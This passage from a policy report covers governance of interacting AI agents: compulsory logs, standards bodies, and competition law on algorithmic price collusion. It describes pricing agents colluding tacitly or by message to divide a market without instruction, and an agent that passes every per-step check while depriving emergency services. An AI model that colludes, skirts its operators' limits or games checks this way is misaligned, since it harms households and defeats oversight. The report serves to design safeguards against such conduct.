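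Changing SHOULD to MUST could solve this problem with little enforcement, because every firm gains once it can count on the others to comply. The two shops that divided a city are a harder case. Each earns an extra 110 a week from the bargain, so a log that exposed it to an auditor would cost each shop far more than 0.10 a job. They will skip or falsify the log unless somebody checks. Reid and colleagues conclude that a shared agreement has to mandate controls against collusion, because the firms best placed to apply them profit from collusion.

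### One log in three settings

Who can do the mandating depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, according to the minimum governance that all the interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Who can require a log | What happens to a firm or team that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its management | Management switches off the agent |
| Several organisations under an agreement | The marketplace operator, or the members jointly | It faces suspension or a claim for breach of contract |
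| Open environment | Nobody for everyone, though each firm can set terms for its own partners | Some agents decline to deal with it |

In a courier firm that owns all its agents, managers can log every action, message and hand-off. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, makes such logging mandatory, so insurers and customers can require it by insisting on certification. Reid and colleagues note that even with every record, investigators may struggle to find the decisive step, and that there may be no such step if many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm.

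A firm can also leave this tier without noticing. If it builds a booking assistant for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now has two principals, and the firm's log covers only its own side.

In a marketplace, the carrier's log has to be compatible with the shop's. This requires a shared format, a shared way of identifying agents, and protection against later changes to the records. Each firm signs its own agents' records, so the shop can hold the carrier to its claim that a van arrived at 14:20 and check that claim against the record from its own door. The marketplace operator can require all this in its terms and reject any order without a log entry. If the members govern themselves, they have to agree on each change to the rules, which may take months. Reid and colleagues compare these arrangements to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine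 because both countries follow a shared international framework.

On the open web, the shop's agent may find a van firm that doesn't belong to any common scheme. The shop can insist on signed records, limit how much it spends, or walk away. It can also keep its own log, but that may only show that an unverified name promised a delivery. Companies that run agent platforms can issue identities to agents on those platforms, but nobody does this for agents that people run on their own computers.

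Reid and colleagues see a possible model in Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. Its certificates became nearly universal, but no one has the standing or funding to do the same for agents. Browser makers also helped encryption spread by warning visitors about unencrypted sites. Cloud companies and payment networks could apply similar pressure, for instance by refusing payments from agents with no identifiable principal.

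Halting trading is harder to arrange than keeping a log. A marketplace can stop its own agents, but no operator can stop a failure spreading across several platforms. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business in an attempt to stop such a failure.

### Standards, drafts and discussions

The published standards mostly cover how agents connect. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, accepted A2A as a "Growth Stage" project, according to A2A Protocol. The foundation already had MCP. Developers can build on both today, and on Ecma's natural-language standard. These documents govern messages, tasks and logins, but none forbids sellers from dividing a market or limits how many agents may act at once.

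Work at the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, is at an earlier stage. In slides for a July 2026 IETF session, representatives of China Mobile, Huawei and Nokia argued that separate efforts risked fragmenting the field (IETF, 2026). The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record that one participant asked what gap the work would fill. Another suggested that "fragmentation" might just be early experimentation and questioned whether the IETF was the right place to define frameworks.

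Two articles, both apparently machine-written, describe the proposal and the response to it. Forkast reported that it included a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, and that a separate proposal, DAWN, would help agents find one another through the internet's domain name system. In *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, Hayes (2026) reported that participants strongly supported forming a working group but rejected its initial scope by 124 to 38. The IETF's leadership approves new groups, so these figures are better read as a measure of opinion in the room than as a decision.

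The closest IETF work to a shared log is AUDIT, the exploratory session on delegation and traceability at the IETF's November meeting. Its agenda listed privacy, a draft charter, and the difference between logging and auditing as topics, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. Even if the idea succeeds, a finished standard is probably years away.

Other IETF groups have narrower tasks. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes one whose work lets publishers state whether AI systems may use their content but doesn't check whether anyone complies. Another, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for bots to prove their identity to websites. Flanagan found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than one might expect.

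The W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group plans to explore and define how agents find one another, negotiate roles and prove their identity. W3C community groups can publish reports, but these aren't W3C standards.

NIST promotes standards without imposing them. Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, NIST supports industry-led standards with voluntary guidelines, works to remove barriers between protocols, and funds research on identity and security. Booth's identity tenets are also advisory.

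Security guidance is more developed. For single agents, Reid and colleagues recommend several guides, including *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its intelligence partners, and a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. The OWASP list also covers failures that cascade from one agent to another.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes closer to addressing system-wide failure. It sets out ten voluntary practices, such as monitoring agents, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover incidents in which agents, without instruction, compromise the limits their operator has set. Two pricing agents told to maximise profit may collude in a way their operators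 welcome without crossing any such limit, so the practices may not cover them.

Lotfi and Karim identify a related gap between tool protocols, which determine which actions an agent can take, and industry rules, which often govern whole sequences of actions. No deployed system connects the two. An agent that manages a mobile network could pass every check while taking a little capacity from the emergency services at each step, and leave them short for longer than the rules allow.

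Reid and colleagues' analytical report for the Australian government contains the most specific proposals on collusion of any of these documents. They suggest that marketplaces watch for synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce one another, and matching responses to supply or demand, but they don't prescribe any of these measures.

### Competition law without a conspiracy

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty to agreeing with other sellers to fix the prices of posters sold on Amazon. The sellers used software to carry out the agreement, but the case was easy for prosecutors because people had made it.

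Cases about shared software are harder. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software let competing landlords share private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models on that data only once it is at least 12 months old. The 12-month wait resembles the delays discussed earlier for marketplaces, but it applies only to private data, not to published rents.

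Companies don't break federal law just by using the same pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for several Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program. The guests who sued hadn't shown that the licences restrained competition, and each hotel remained free to reject the recommended prices.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has prohibited businesses from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The definition covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It leaves unclear whether two shops share a "method" if each runs its own agent on the same language model. A 2025 New York law restricts landlords' use of rent-setting software that combines data from several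 landlords.

EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, an online booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it. In 2023 the European Commission's guidelines added that a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee under its direction. Firms may still adapt independently to what their rivals do.

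The law would treat the two shops very differently depending on how they came to divide the city:

| What happened | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| The owners agreed, and their agents carried it out | Illegal | Illegal |
| Both shops gave private data to one pricing service and followed its advice | Depends largely on evidence of an agreement | Probably illegal |
| The agents agreed by message, without instructions | Unsettled | Probably illegal, though the owners may dispute that they knew |
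| Each agent only watched the other shop's public prices and sales | Generally legal | Generally legal |

Households lose 340 a week in every row. The last row shows the tacit collusion that language models reached in many of the pricing experiments. Existing law covers this case least. When agents do exchange messages, a court has to decide whether software can make an agreement on behalf of an owner who never knew about it. Reid and colleagues observe that, for many general legal principles, nobody has yet worked out how they apply to agents' conduct.

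An owner who finds the proposal "You take the north" in the log and keeps collecting the profits will struggle to claim ignorance. A careful owner would stop the agent, reject the proposal in writing and consider reporting it. Less careful owners might choose not to keep logs, which is another reason to make logs compulsory and to base liability on what an owner should have known.

A marketplace can act without waiting for the courts. Its terms can forbid sellers to divide territories, whether or not they have an agreement, and it can penalise the pattern of sales, as the *Institutional AI* experiment did. This works only if the operator wants competition, and an operator that is paid a share of each sale may not want it.

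### One standard or several

Developers have many protocols to choose from. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several besides MCP and A2A, including three that share the initials ACP. David Mooter, an analyst whom Branscombe interviewed, calls the situation "a land grab".

A common standard would make many safeguards easier to apply. The shop's log and the carrier's log are easier to combine if they use the same format, and an auditor who has learned that format can read them all. Researchers can also examine one text closely, as Lotfi and colleagues did with A2ABreak, and a correction then helps everyone who adopts it. Reid and colleagues warn that if the large vendors choose different standards, or implement one standard differently, firms that buy from different vendors may be unable to share infrastructure.

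But a mistake in a common standard spreads to the products that follow it. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, and it affected nearly every device that implemented the standard correctly. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, by contrast, was a programming error in OpenSSL, one of several programs that encrypted web traffic, so sites that used another program were unaffected. Having several independent implementations of a standard therefore protects against errors in code but not against errors in the standard itself.

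The implementations also have to be developed independently, which separate ownership doesn't guarantee. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. If a few companies' coding agents write most of this software, programs from unrelated firms may contain the same mistakes. Lotfi and Karim report that security researchers catalogued 99 flaws related to MCP in 2025 alone.

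Large vendors might also shape a standard to suit themselves. Branscombe notes that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. Companies can sway a standard even when the process is open. In 1980 the association that publishes the National Electrical Code voted on whether to allow plastic conduit for wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Because many governments wrote the code into law, the vote could keep plastic conduit out of buildings across the country. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers were not immune from competition law.

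Neutral governance is the usual safeguard against control by a single vendor. A2A's maintainers argue that the Agentic AI Foundation provides this protection and lets the community shape the protocol's development. This is an improvement, because Google can no longer change A2A as it pleases. But the foundation's largest founding members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It can balance these companies against one another more easily than it can represent a small shop, or the households that pay more when agents collude. It would help if the foundation published drafts and votes, capped the votes of any one company, and paid for consumer groups and independent security researchers to attend.

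Another danger is settling on a standard too early. FIPA's standards were ready long before most developers had a use for them. If everyone adopts a protocol before discovering what agents need, replacing it means persuading thousands of firms to change at once. Waiting is also risky. Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build while open networks of agents are still forming, and may be impossible to add once agents operate on them at scale.

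Extensions let maintainers delay some of these choices. An A2A agent can list additions to the protocol on its Agent Card and mark them as required, so a marketplace could demand a signed-log extension before the main standard does. If the extension works well, the maintainers can later make it a MUST in the main standard. Until then, it protects only those who insist on it, and if every marketplace invents its own, the logs will be incompatible.

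It seems sensible to standardize the narrow parts first, such as how to identify a principal and what a log entry must contain. Firms have little to gain from competing over these, and other safeguards depend on them. Standards for how agents negotiate or divide up work can come later, since developers are still finding out what works, and a mistake is easier to reverse when only one marketplace has made it.
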